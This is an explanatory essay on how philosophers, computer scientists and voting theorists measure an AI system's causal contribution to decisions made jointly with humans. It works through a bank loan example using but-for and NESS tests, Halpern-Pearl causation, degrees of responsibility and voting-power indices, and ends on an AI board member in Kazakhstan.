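# Measuring an AI system's causal contribution to decisions made jointly with humans

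## What does it mean for an AI system to contribute to a decision made with people?

People and AI systems now make many decisions together. The system scores, screens, recommends or votes, and people vote, approve or override. An AI system's causal contribution to such a decision is how much its output helped bring about the outcome, which is a separate question from fault. Philosophers, computer scientists, engineers and voting theorists have proposed ways to measure this contribution. Their measures often give different results for the same case, partly because they measure different things.

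For example, three agents might have a say in a loan application: an AI system M and two bank officers, A and B. The bank could arrange their work in three ways.

- In the panel, M, A and B each vote to approve or reject, without seeing one another's votes. Two rejections refuse the loan.
- In the chain, M screens the application first. A sees only the files that M passes, and the bank grants the loan only if both M and A pass the file. B takes no part.
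- In the advice procedure, A and B see M's recommendation, and then the panel votes under the same rule as before.

Suppose the bank turns an applicant down, and she asks how much the machine had to do with it.

### Three answers that fail

She might look for whoever acted last. In the panel nobody did, because the votes are simultaneous. In the chain, M acts last on every file it stops, and A acts last on every file M passes. This rule would therefore credit every granted loan to A alone, although no loan gets through without M. In the advice procedure, the officers vote after reading the recommendation, so even an officer who simply copies it acts after M.

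People are still drawn to the rule. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of how people explain events, describes an experiment by Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram in which participants played a teacher choosing exam questions. Participants who learned that the students had already studied chose easier questions than those who learned that the students had yet to start. They seem to have expected more blame for a hard exam when their own choice came second. In other words, people find it easier to imagine undoing recent events. But an event's position in time doesn't reliably predict whether people will imagine undoing it. In another experiment in the review, a man comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. When asked to undo something, participants overwhelmingly chose his deliberate stop at a bar, regardless of where it came among the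 causes of his delay.

The amount of work each member does is no better as a measure of contribution. M may read every line of every file while A and B spend four minutes on each, but the panel's rule still gives each of them one vote. Shares of work also add up to 100 percent by construction, which contributions to an outcome need not do. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, make this objection to equating a country's responsibility for climate change with its cumulative emissions. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, an additive score gives each of them half the responsibility of a lone shooter, which is too little on some intuitions and in the legal theory of complicity. To avoid this, a measure must either let the group's total exceed 100 percent or not be additive. They also point out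 that climate damage does not grow in proportion to emissions, since an ice sheet can pass a tipping point. The panel's rule has a threshold too, because one rejection is not enough for a refusal and a third adds nothing to the second. Some respectable measures do produce shares that add up, but they calculate them from what each agent could change, not from hours of work.

Suppose the bank's manual gives the officers formal authority to decide and states that M merely assists. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, separate role responsibility, which covers the operator's duties, from causal responsibility, which is the operator's actual contribution to outcomes. The two can differ for several reasons. An operator may lack the authority that the role requires, or may have it but depend on an opaque system for everything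 she knows about the case. She may also be free to override any decision and still hardly change the probabilities of the outcomes, because of how the machine and its environment behave. In their analysis, the human share of causal responsibility is often low even when the human performs major functions. The model assumes a stable system and full knowledge of both partners' characteristics, so this result shows that the gap can be large but is weaker evidence of how often it is. Because a large gap is possible, the applicant can't determine from the manual alone what the officers changed.

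### Writing the decision as a model

Order, effort and rank all leave out a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels by the kind of comparison they require. Questions at the lowest level concern association, such as how often M's recommendation matches the final decision. A near-perfect match could arise because the officers follow M, or because all three react to the same bad credit history, and the match alone is not enough to tell which. Questions at the second level concern intervention, such as what happens if the bank makes M reject. Questions at the top level are counterfactual, such as what would have happened to this applicant had M voted the other way, given what did happen. Information from a lower level is never enough to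 answer a question at a higher one. Pearl notes that even a controlled experiment cannot answer counterfactual questions, because nobody can rerun it on the same patients without the drug they received.

The usual tool for such questions is the structural causal model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes as currently the most popular way to connect causation with counterfactuals. It is a set of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others, so one can work out what follows if one variable changes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives a plain introduction. Exogenous variables, such as the applicant's history or an officer's mood, get their values from outside the model. The equations determine the rest, which are called endogenous. Halpern compares the equals sign to an assignment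 in a computer program, where the right-hand side sets the left-hand side and never the reverse. The equations can therefore show that votes produce a refusal and not the other way round.

For the panel, let M, A and B each equal 1 for a vote to reject and 0 for a vote to approve, and let R equal 1 if the bank refuses the loan. The voting rule is then one equation:

R = 1 if M + A + B ≥ 2, and R = 0 otherwise.

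An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. If we set M to 1, whatever value it would otherwise have taken, the rule becomes R = 1 if A + B ≥ 1, so one officer's rejection is enough to refuse the loan. This rule holds for any application, but whether a given applicant gets her loan depends on how A and B vote.

A counterfactual applies the same change to a particular case about which something is already known. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes the procedure as conditioning on what one observed and then intervening. Suppose the bank refused a loan although M voted to approve it. With M = 0, the equation yields a refusal only if A = 1 and B = 1, so both officers must have voted to reject. Changing M to 1 while holding their votes fixed gives three rejections, and the bank still refuses the loan. The intervention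 alone did not determine the result because the officers' votes were unknown, but here they can be inferred from the refusal and M's vote.

In the advice procedure the officers' votes need equations of their own, because they may depend on M:

A = f_A(M, U_A) and B = f_B(M, U_B).

U_A stands for everything else that influences officer A, and f_A for how A turns advice and other considerations into a vote. If M's own vote repeats its recommendation, then changing M changes the count directly and may also change the other two votes. The case record is now less informative than it was in the panel. If A rejected after M recommended approval, the record doesn't show how A would have voted had M recommended rejection. Working that out requires f_A, which the record doesn't contain.

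Halpern argues that using causal equations to determine causes is not circular, because the equations only express the effects of interventions, not what caused what on a given occasion. He adds that people usually agree on the equations even when they dispute the cause. He also accepts that two closely related models can lead to opposite conclusions about the same event. He considers this an advantage because it moves the argument to which model better describes the world. In his example, smoking can never be a cause of lung cancer in a model that has no variable for smoking.

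The reply works well for the panel, because the bank's manual states the panel's rule. It works less well for the advice procedure, where the analyst has to assume how A responds to M. Leaving M out of f_A assumes that the advice has no effect, while setting f_A equal to M assumes that A always follows it. Either assumption largely determines M's contribution before any calculation, and a bank and a rejected applicant seem unlikely to agree on one.

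The comparison also requires choosing whose behaviour to change, and what to change it to. A coalition is any set of agents considered together, whether or not they have agreed to cooperate. M and A form a coalition whenever we ask what they could have changed together, even if A distrusts the machine.

A baseline is the alternative we compare with the AI system's actual behaviour. It can be no system, another system, or the opposite output. Using "no system" as the baseline for the panel requires some care, because removing M leaves two voters, and the bank must then decide whether one rejection is enough to refuse the loan.

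### Contribution, responsibility and blame

An agent's causal contribution is the effect of its choice on the outcome. Responsibility in the everyday sense adds that the agent should answer for it, and blame adjusts responsibility for what the agent knew or should have known. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) shows how far causation and blame can diverge, using the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets, the rest hold blanks, and no marksman knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. Only the marksman with the live bullets caused the death, but under the paper's definition each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because before firing each thought he had a one in ten chance of being the killer.

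In the loan example, suppose M votes to reject an application because a data supplier dropped a digit from the applicant's income. M's vote contributes as much to the refusal as it would have if the figure were correct. Blame, however, depends on who could have caught the error, which may be the supplier, the bank or an officer who skipped a check.

Other accounts require more than causal contribution for moral responsibility. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) calls an agent causally responsible if its actions were in some way a causal factor in the outcome, and "agentively" responsible only if it also knew that they could or would lead to that outcome. On this account, agentive responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which the paper does not formalise because philosophers disagree widely about its criteria. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner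 (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take moral responsibility to require causation, blameworthiness and intention together. A finding that M contributed to a refusal is therefore only part of the basis for a moral judgement. It may not be possible to complete such a judgement about M itself, since it is unclear what it would mean for a loan-scoring system to know or intend anything.

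Much of the literature uses "responsibility" to mean causal contribution alone. Chockler and Halpern call their best-known measure the degree of responsibility, although it deliberately excludes intentions. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise evaluates an agent's contribution by how the outcome would change if the agent had acted differently. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) acknowledges that the word has several meanings and uses a demanding one, under which an agent is responsible only if it had an action that would have guaranteed prevention of the outcome, whatever the others did. A claim that an AI system was "responsible" for a refusal could rest on any of these definitions, and none of them determines who is accountable to the applicant.

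### One case or many, before or after

The applicant wants to know whether M contributed to her own refusal, while a regulator may want to know how M affects refusals in general. Philosophers call claims about a single case like hers claims of token, singular or actual causation, and distinguish them from general claims about how one variable affects another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Metaphysics of Causation*).

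Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, report both kinds of contribution, average and individual, for one system. They simulated the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays. A weaker neural network decided the images it was confident about and passed the rest to a stronger network, which stood in for a doctor. The baseline was the stronger network deciding every image. Compared with that baseline, the F1-score, an accuracy measure that reflects both false alarms and missed cases, fell from 0.896 to 0.831. They also sorted the individual errors and found 85 that the baseline would have made too and 73 that it would have avoided. The fall in the average score doesn't show which group a particular patient's misdiagnosis belongs to. It is also a net figure, because any image that only the weaker network would have got right offsets an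 added error. No actual doctor took part, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about hospitals.

Douer and Meyer argue that system designers need the average over the distribution of future events, and they criticize Chockler and Halpern's measure for describing only one known set of actions and its outcome. That criticism is fair for a designer, but it doesn't apply to the applicant, who has only one set of actions to ask about.

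Designers ask about an AI system's contribution before a decision is made, as a bank does when choosing between the panel and the chain, while applicants ask afterwards. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) treats a joint decision as a game. It defines forward responsibility over all the ways the game could go, and backward responsibility over the one way it went. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), a coalition has forward responsibility only if it has a strategy that avoids the outcome in the game as a whole. Heitzig and Hiller link forward responsibility to duty and backward responsibility to accountability.

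Whether a question concerns past or future decisions is separate from whether it concerns a single case or an average. People easily confuse the two distinctions because designers tend to want averages in advance and complainants want to know about single cases afterwards. But an audit of last year's refusals averages over past decisions, and Officer A, hesitating over one file, is considering a single decision that has not yet been made.

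A person's degree of blame depends on whether it is judged by what they believed before the outcome or after it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies after taking a drug. Before the treatment, she may have thought a fatal reaction very unlikely. After the death, she will think it more likely that the drug was the cause, so her degree of blame is probably higher when judged by her later beliefs.

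Heitzig and Hiller would go further and not let luck lower the score at all. In one of their examples, an agent shoots at a prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded. They assign the shooter full backward responsibility even if the gun was empty, so that nobody can avoid responsibility by pointing to a lucky outcome. This is attractive as a claim about moral responsibility, which is their subject, but it would be strange to report it as causal contribution, because the empty gun did nothing to the prisoner.

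## What if the same decision would have been reached anyway?

The simplest way to find out whether M contributed to a refusal is to change M's vote and see whether the bank would still have refused. This is the but-for test, which counts an agent's choice as a cause if the outcome would have been different had the agent chosen differently. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes it as the standard test in law and proves that anything that passes it is also a cause under three more elaborate definitions, discussed below. The test is therefore reliable when it finds a cause, but it can be wrong when it finds none.

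Suppose M and A on the panel vote to reject and B votes to approve. If M's vote changes, only one rejection remains and the applicant gets her loan. The same is true of A, so both are pivotal: each could have changed the outcome, given how the others voted. Changing B's vote would only add a third rejection. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord, 2014) sets out the standard view in rational choice theory. When an option wins by a single vote, the votes for it are jointly sufficient and individually necessary, so each winning voter can claim to have brought about the result.

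If B also rejects, changing any single vote still leaves two rejections, and the bank still refuses. None of the three votes passes the test, even though they were the bank's only reason to refuse. This is called redundancy, which means that more causes were present than the outcome needed. M did the same thing in both cases, and only B's vote differs.

We could apply the test to groups instead. If M and A both switch, the bank grants the loan, so the pair passes, as does any other pair. But M, A and B together also pass, and so does a group made up of M, A and the colour of A's pen. A test for groups therefore needs some rule for excluding irrelevant factors such as the pen's colour.

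### When M gets there first

The chain raises a different problem. M stops a file, and A, who would have rejected it, never sees it. Let D equal 1 if A would reject the file on reading it, and let A equal 1 only if A actually does so. Then:

A = 1 if M = 0 and D = 1, and A = 0 otherwise.

R = 1 if M = 1 or A = 1, and R = 0 otherwise.

Here M = 1 and D = 1, so A = 0 and R = 1. If we change M to 0, the file reaches A, who rejects it, so R is still 1. M's rejection therefore fails the but-for test. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome before a second sufficient cause can act.

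Most people would still say that M caused this refusal. The unanimous panel had two other rejections besides M's, but in the chain M's was the only one, and A never opened the file. Beckers (2020) uses a case with the same structure in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*. A trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee plainly killed the victim, even though the victim would have died either way.

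The but-for test would also have an odd practical result here. The more closely M's rejections matched A's, the fewer refusals M would count as having caused. If A would have rejected every file that M stopped, M would count as having caused none of those refusals, even though it made all of them.

### The NESS test

Legal theorists have an older answer, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which Richard Wright developed in the 1980s from a 1959 account by Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if a set of actual conditions was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it, even if the outcome would have happened anyway.

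In the 3–0 refusal, M's and A's votes form a sufficient set, because two rejections are enough for a refusal. Without M's vote the set is no longer sufficient, so M's vote is a cause. The same reasoning applies to A's and B's votes. In the 2–1 refusal, B's approval is not a cause, because no sufficient set needs it. According to Beckers, Wright calls being necessary to a sufficient set weak necessity, and but-for necessity strong.

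The test also works for the chain, but excluding A as a cause requires a careful definition of sufficiency. M's rejection is sufficient on its own, so M is a cause. But D = 1 also guarantees a refusal, since the bank refuses the loan whatever M does. If sufficiency meant only a guarantee, A's attitude would be a cause of a refusal A knew nothing about. Wright avoids this by distinguishing what follows logically from what follows by causal laws whose conditions were all met in the actual case. "If A rejects, the bank refuses" is a causal law, but its condition wasn't met because A didn't reject anything.

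Wright distrusted attempts to put his NESS test into structural equations, but Beckers does so by reading each equation as a bundle of causal laws. A direct NESS cause of a variable's value is a necessary part of a set of conditions that suffices for that value under the variable's own equation. A chain of direct NESS causes links any other NESS cause to the outcome. A's attitude could cause a refusal only through an actual rejection by A, which did not happen here, so no such chain links the attitude to this refusal.

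Allowing chains has a drawback, though. Suppose M passes the file and A then rejects it. A's rejection required both M's pass and A's dislike of the file, so M's pass is a direct NESS cause of A's rejection. A's rejection is in turn a direct NESS cause of the refusal, so M's decision to pass the file caused the bank to refuse it. Beckers finds the same kind of result in an example about throwing rocks and calls it unacceptable.

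Under his repair, the Counterfactual NESS definition, a choice is a cause only if some alternative choice would not have led to the same outcome by the same route or by part of it. M's pass led to the refusal through A. A rejection by M would have led there directly, with no new steps, so the pass is not a cause. When M rejects a file that A would have rejected, the actual route is direct and the alternative adds a step through A, so M's rejection is a cause. I find no fault with either verdict, although both now depend heavily on which steps the modeller includes in a route.

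### Halpern and Pearl's actual causes

Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for test and changed the circumstances in which one applies it. Under their original definition, from 2001, M's vote is an actual cause of the refusal if it meets three conditions:

1. M voted to reject and the bank refused.
2. Under some setting of the other variables, called a contingency, changing M's vote changes the outcome. The contingency must also pass a check, explained below.
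3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. This removes A's pen.

Under the contingency that B approves, the 3–0 refusal becomes a 2–1 refusal in which M's vote is pivotal. M's vote was therefore a cause of the actual, unanimous refusal, and by symmetry so were the other two votes.

The check handles preemption. Without it, A's attitude would count as a cause in the chain, because if M had passed the file, the refusal would have depended on D. The check requires that the supposed cause still produce the outcome in the contingency even when we reset variables along its path to their actual values. A did not in fact reject the file. If M passes it and we hold A at "did not reject", the bank grants the loan even though A dislikes the file. A's attitude therefore fails the check, while M's rejection satisfies it because it leads to a refusal whatever A does.

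The 2001 definition allowed too wide a choice of contingencies. In one counterexample, a man loads a second man's gun, the second man never fires it, and a third man shoots the prisoner. The definition counts the loading as a cause of death, because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. Halpern and Pearl amended the definition in 2005 so that the loading no longer counts as a cause.

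The amendment left other problems unsolved. If 17 people vote for one candidate and 2 for another, the two losing voters are not causes of the winner's victory. But both become causes of it, despite having voted against the winner, if the ballot also includes a third candidate who receives no votes. In the contingency where eight of the winner's supporters switch to the third candidate, the count is 9–2–8, and the winner would be tied if either losing voter also switched to the third candidate.

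Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that structural equations alone could not settle such matters and added a theory of defaults, which concerns what normally happens. He also gave a definition motivated by Wright's NESS test and found conditions under which it agrees with Halpern and Pearl's definition, conditions that hold in every example the two had considered. Beckers denies that Halpern's version captures Wright's test. He points to the case where the supervisor fires and the trainee does not. The victim's death then depends on the supervisor's shot, but Halpern's version does not count that shot as a cause.

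Halpern's 2015 revision removes most of the freedom. A contingency may only hold other variables at the values they actually had, so we can no longer suppose that B approved when B in fact rejected. The reasoning is that when we call one thing the cause and not another, we point to what actually happened.

In the 3–0 refusal, no single vote is now a cause. If we change M's vote and freeze either or both of the others, the bank still refuses. If we change both M's and A's votes, it grants the loan, and neither change alone would have been enough. M's and A's votes therefore jointly form a cause, as do the other two pairs of votes. All three votes together do not, because one is superfluous. Halpern calls each member of a joint cause "part of a cause" and remarks that these parts often match what people ordinarily call causes.

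In the chain, M's rejection is a cause by itself, because if we hold A fixed at "did not reject" and change M to a pass, the loan goes through. So the revision distinguishes redundant votes, which are joint causes, from a preempting rejection, which is a cause on its own, while the but-for test treats them alike. The revision also no longer counts the losing voters in the 17–2–0 election as causes.

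Any part of a cause under the revision is also a cause under the two earlier definitions, but the reverse doesn't hold. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is right, and he defends his by how well it handles examples.

### From yes or no to a degree

All these definitions count M's vote as a cause, or part of one, in both the 2–1 and the 3–0 refusal. Many people feel that it mattered more in the first. Chockler and Halpern built their degree of responsibility to express that difference. It is

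1/(1 + k),

where k is the fewest other changes needed to make the agent pivotal. An agent whose choice was not a cause gets 0. They defined the degree on the original Halpern–Pearl definition, so a "change" means setting another variable to a value it did not have.

In the 3–0 panel, one other member has to switch before M becomes pivotal, so k = 1 and M's degree is 1/2. The same is true of A and B. In the 2–1 panel, k = 0 and each rejecting voter has degree 1. In Chockler and Halpern's example of an 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes pivotal, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, the degree is 1/501. In general, if an option needs m votes and receives v, each vote for it has degree 1/(v − m + 1).

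This formula no longer works under the 2015 revision, which does not allow anyone's vote to change merely to set up a contingency. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) gives a replacement. Take a cause that includes the agent's choice, count its variables, and add the number of other variables that must be frozen at their actual values. The degree is 1/n, where n is the smallest such total. In the 3–0 panel, M's and A's votes form a joint cause and nothing needs freezing, so n = 2. In the 11–0 election, a joint cause consists of six votes, so n = 6.

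The two formulas agree on all these votes but disagree about the chain. M's rejection becomes pivotal once we hold A fixed at "did not reject". Chockler and Halpern's formula doesn't count this as a change, because A keeps its actual value, but the later formula counts A because it is held fixed.

| Agent's choice | But-for test | 2004 degree | Degree under the 2015 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rejection in a 2–1 refusal | passes | 1 | 1 |
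| The approval in a 2–1 refusal | fails | 0 | 0 |
| Any vote in a 3–0 refusal | fails | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any vote in an 11–0 election | fails | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| M stops a file in the chain that A would have rejected | fails | 1 | 1/2 |

Both values in the last row follow from published definitions, but one is double the other, which matters to anyone who wants to use the number in a dispute. A bank that reports a degree of responsibility for a screening system should say which formula it used.

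### Objections to the number

If two banks both refuse an applicant 3–0, M's degree is 1/2 at each, even if B nearly approved the applicant at the first bank and rejects everyone at the second. This is because k is the number of votes that would have to change, regardless of how likely they were to change. Douer and Meyer object to the measure partly on this ground. They argue that it is deterministic, although people don't work with automation in a deterministic world.

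Chockler and Halpern can reply that the degree deliberately takes the facts as known. Anyone unsure of the facts can average the degree over the possible situations, as their notion of blame does. They also consider letting the analyst rule out unreasonable contingencies. If neither A nor B would ever approve such a file, ruling out their approval reduces M's degree to 0. But this refinement is crude because a contingency is either allowed or not, so an officer who approves one file in a thousand counts the same as one who approves every second file. Averaging is better, but it requires probabilities that the case record doesn't contain.

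The degree also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In the chain, a careless modeller might leave out whether A actually rejected the file and say only that the bank refuses if M rejects or A is inclined to. A's attitude and M are then interchangeable, and each gets 1/2 under the 2004 formula. If the model includes A's actual rejection, M gets 1 and A's attitude gets 0. If the analyst then rules out the contingency in which A reads a file, dislikes it and still doesn't reject it, M's degree goes back to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern report the same three values for the example that Beckers borrows, in which Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have.

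Adding variables can change the result for the panel too. Suppose the bank's software records whether a refusal was split or unanimous, and in the causal model the bank refuses if either box is ticked. In a 3–0 refusal, the "split" box is empty. If we hold it empty and change M's vote, the refusal is no longer unanimous, so neither box is ticked and the bank makes the loan. Under the 2015 definition, M's vote changes from part of a cause to a cause on its own. Its degree rises from 1/2 to 1 under the 2004 formula but stays at 1/2 under the later one.

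Halpern discusses a forest fire model with this structure and considers the result a feature. Including such variables suggests that we care how the outcome came about, and M's vote affected that. This is a fair reply if the analyst chose the variables for a reason, but it is less reassuring if the bank's log just happened to have those two fields. I think the sensible safeguard is to fix the variables before anyone computes a degree.

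The result also depends on which values each variable can take. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and a second dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. Under the revision, only the first company is a cause. Under the older definitions, the second is also a cause, but only if the first could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. Similarly, if a bank added up risk points, whether an officer's 60 points counted as a cause alongside M's 100 under the older definitions would depend on whether M could give a score in between, or only 0 or 100.

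Another objection is that the degrees are not shares of a whole. They add up to 2 in a 2–1 refusal, to 3/2 in a 3–0 refusal and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election, rather than to 1. Halpern gives an example in which one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both support the winner. If the first may split the block, the second has degree 1/2, because a 500–500 split would make the single vote critical, yet nobody would give the second voter half the credit. Douer and Meyer add that people and machines are rarely full substitutes or full complements. They argue that the degree cannot divide responsibility between people and machines because their functions are interdependent.

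The objection is right about division, but the degree was never meant to divide anything, and it is more useful as a measure of redundancy. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to assess fault tolerance. If a component has degree 1/3 for some outcome, the system can survive the simultaneous failure of two components. Similarly, M's 1/2 in a 3–0 refusal means that the refusal would have stood if any one member had changed their mind. This is a fact about the panel as much as about M, though an applicant who hears "one half" will probably take it to mean something else.

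### Can a vote count without changing anything?

Every measure so far, except the original NESS test, checks for a change in the outcome, in either actual or altered circumstances. Berker (2025), in *How Your Vote Determines a Winner*, an early workshop draft, argues that looking for such a change is misguided. In his view, votes ground a result, which is the philosopher's term for making something the case without causing it. For example, Socrates' death made Xanthippe a widow, but no causal process ran from his death to her widowhood. In the same way, a refusal by the panel consists in a majority of rejections.

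If that is right, asking what would have happened otherwise is a poor test. When two people are in a room, each makes it true that somebody is there, although it would still be true if either one left. Berker applies this to a committee of five that passes a measure 4–1. Any three of the four "yes" votes are enough, which gives four sufficient trios, and each "yes" vote belongs to three of them. Each "yes" vote therefore helped pass the measure, though none was pivotal. In the 3–0 loan refusal, any two votes were enough, which gives three sufficient pairs, and M's vote belongs to two of them.

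Berker refuses to turn such counts into fractions of responsibility, partly because the fractions would depend on how finely we describe the facts. Suppose we say that M's and A's votes were each half responsible for a 2–1 refusal. M's vote might itself consist of two facts: that M's score fell below a cutoff, and that the bank treats such scores as rejections. Counting these separately gives three facts behind the refusal, so the share for A's vote falls from a half to a third even though nothing in the world has changed.

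Berker also denies that extra votes dilute the contribution of the others, just as a second person entering a room doesn't make the first any less present. This conflicts with Chockler and Halpern, who start from the intuition that a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Berker finds even the word "pivotal" wrong, because in a 2–1 refusal M's vote produced the outcome only together with A's, so neither vote decided the matter alone.

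His strongest evidence comes from how people hold voters to account. When the US Supreme Court rules 6–3, critics blame all six justices in the majority, and they would want an investigation if one of the six had a conflict of interest. The same seems true of the loan panel. If M had voted to reject because of a corrupted file, the applicant would still have a complaint, even though the two officers' votes were enough to refuse the loan.

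A defender of counterfactual tests can concede all of this about the but-for test and object that the more elaborate definitions already account for it. Halpern's revision makes M's vote part of a cause in a 3–0 refusal, and the joint causes are the same three pairs that Berker would list as grounds. The lists can differ in other cases, such as the 4–1 committee, where the grounds are trios but the joint causes are pairs, since two defections would have defeated the measure. Even there, both lists include all four "yes" voters and leave out the dissenter. The two approaches therefore disagree less about which votes mattered than Berker's rejection of counterfactuals suggests.

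The counterfactual approach is also still needed for everything that happens before the votes are counted. Even if votes ground a refusal, M's recommendation does not ground officer A's vote. We can find out whether it influenced A only by asking what A would have done with different advice. Berker's account fits the simultaneous panel best and is least useful for the advice procedure, where much of an AI system's contribution may lie.

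Berker's view is still useful for the chain, because two rules can give the same result for every combination of inputs and still assign those inputs different roles. One rule might refuse the loan if either M or A rejects it. Another might refuse it if M rejects it, or if M passes it and A rejects it. Berker holds that when both would reject, A's rejection helps to determine the outcome under the first rule but plays no part under the second. Defenders of counterfactual tests need extra variables to draw that distinction, as in the equations for the chain above.

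The defender's best reply is that whether the system changes the decision is often the very thing the bank needs to know. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, consider someone who votes to change the result. Whether this is rational depends on how the chance of changing the result, multiplied by the importance of the change, compares with the burden of voting. It doesn't depend on whether the voter was on the winning side. Berker himself treats whether to vote in future as a more delicate question than whom to praise or blame for past votes.

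A bank deciding whether to keep M is in much the same position as Liron and Enoch's voter. Suppose it replaced M with a coin. On Berker's account, the coin would help to determine every refusal in which it came up "reject", including all those on which A and B agreed. That may correctly describe how those refusals came about, but it gives the bank no reason to keep the coin or get rid of it. To decide, the bank has to know how often the third vote would be pivotal, and whether it would change those decisions for the better.

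## What do voting-power measures say about an AI system's share?

How often M would be pivotal depends on the panel's rule and on how A and B tend to vote. The theory of voting power starts from the rule alone and ignores what the members know or want, so it treats a machine with a vote the same as a person with one.

Voting-power measures are based on the simple voting game, a list of members and a statement of which coalitions win. A coalition wins if the outcome succeeds when all its members vote for it and everyone else votes against it. Kurz (2018), in *Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions*, also requires that an outcome fails if nobody votes for it and succeeds if everybody does, and that an extra supporter never turns a winning coalition into a losing one.

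If the outcome is a refusal, the panel has four winning coalitions: M and A, M and B, A and B, and all three members. A member is pivotal in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. M is pivotal in its pairs with A and with B, but not in the coalition of all three, because A and B can refuse the loan without it.

### Turning the count into a number

Let s be the number of winning coalitions in which a member is pivotal, w the number of all winning coalitions, and n the number of members. For M, s = 2, w = 4 and n = 3.

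The Penrose measure is

s / 2^(n−1).

The two officers can vote in four ways, and M decides the outcome in the two where they disagree, so M's Penrose measure is 2/4, or 1/2. This is the probability that M is pivotal if all four ways are equally likely.

The normalised Banzhaf index divides a member's s by the sum of all members' s. Each of the three panel members has s = 2, so M's index is 2/6, or 1/3. The members' indices always add up to 1, unlike their Penrose measures.

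Coleman's power to prevent action, which James Coleman introduced in 1971, is

s / w.

For M this is 2/4, or 1/2, which is the probability that M could have prevented a refusal, given that the bank refused and that all combinations of votes leading to a refusal are equally likely. It equals the Penrose measure here only because half of the panel's eight voting patterns lead to a refusal. If a refusal needed all three rejections, M's Penrose measure would fall to 1/4, since M's vote would decide the outcome only when the other two both rejected, but its power to prevent a refusal would rise to 1, since any member could block one.

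The Shapley-Shubik index is the Shapley value of a voting game. Suppose the members join a coalition one at a time, and we go through every order in which they could do so. M's index is the fraction of orders in which its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The panel has six orders, and M arrives second in two of them, so its index is 1/3. As a formula, each losing coalition S that M's arrival would turn into a winning one adds

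|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!,

where |S| is the number of members in S. In the panel, S is either A alone or B alone, and each adds 1/6.

According to Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *InfluenceNet*, the Banzhaf index assumes that all coalitions are equally likely, while the Shapley-Shubik index assumes that all orders are equally likely. Papers use the name "Banzhaf index" for different quantities. *InfluenceNet* uses it for the Penrose measure, while Kurz uses it for both the raw count s and the normalised version. M's Banzhaf index could therefore be 2, 1/2 or 1/3, depending on the paper.

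Voting power can differ greatly from voting weight. In one of Kurz's examples, four members have 5, 4, 3 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 7 to pass. Any two of the first three members can pass it, and the fourth member's vote never changes the outcome. The first three therefore have equal power despite their unequal weights. If M were the fourth member, it would have no voting power, even though it held one of the 13 votes.

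Some joint decisions set an amount rather than give a yes or no. Suppose the bank lends the median of three proposed sums, and A and B propose $10,000 and $14,000. M can then set the loan anywhere from $10,000 to $14,000. Kurz extends the Penrose-Banzhaf idea to such decisions, starting from how far one member can move the result once the others have chosen.

### An AI system with a seat on a board

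An AI system now has a board seat to which these formulas apply. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented SKAI, built on the Kazakh language model Alem LLM, as a digital independent member of its board with voting rights. According to the fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. Marabai reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI would vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions.

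The board's size has changed several times. It had six members on 25 September 2025, according to KASE's stock exchange notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). The government, the fund's only shareholder, elected SKAI the next day, making seven. An eighth member served from December to March, and another joined in April 2026. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including SKAI. It lists four as independent directors, but SKAI is not among them, although the fund had announced it as independent.

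Samruk-Kazyna's board decides by simple majority, according to the fund's annual report, *Board of Directors and its Committees*. Kazakhstan's Law on Joint Stock Companies, as translated on the legal database Adilet, gives each director one vote and by default requires a majority of those attending.

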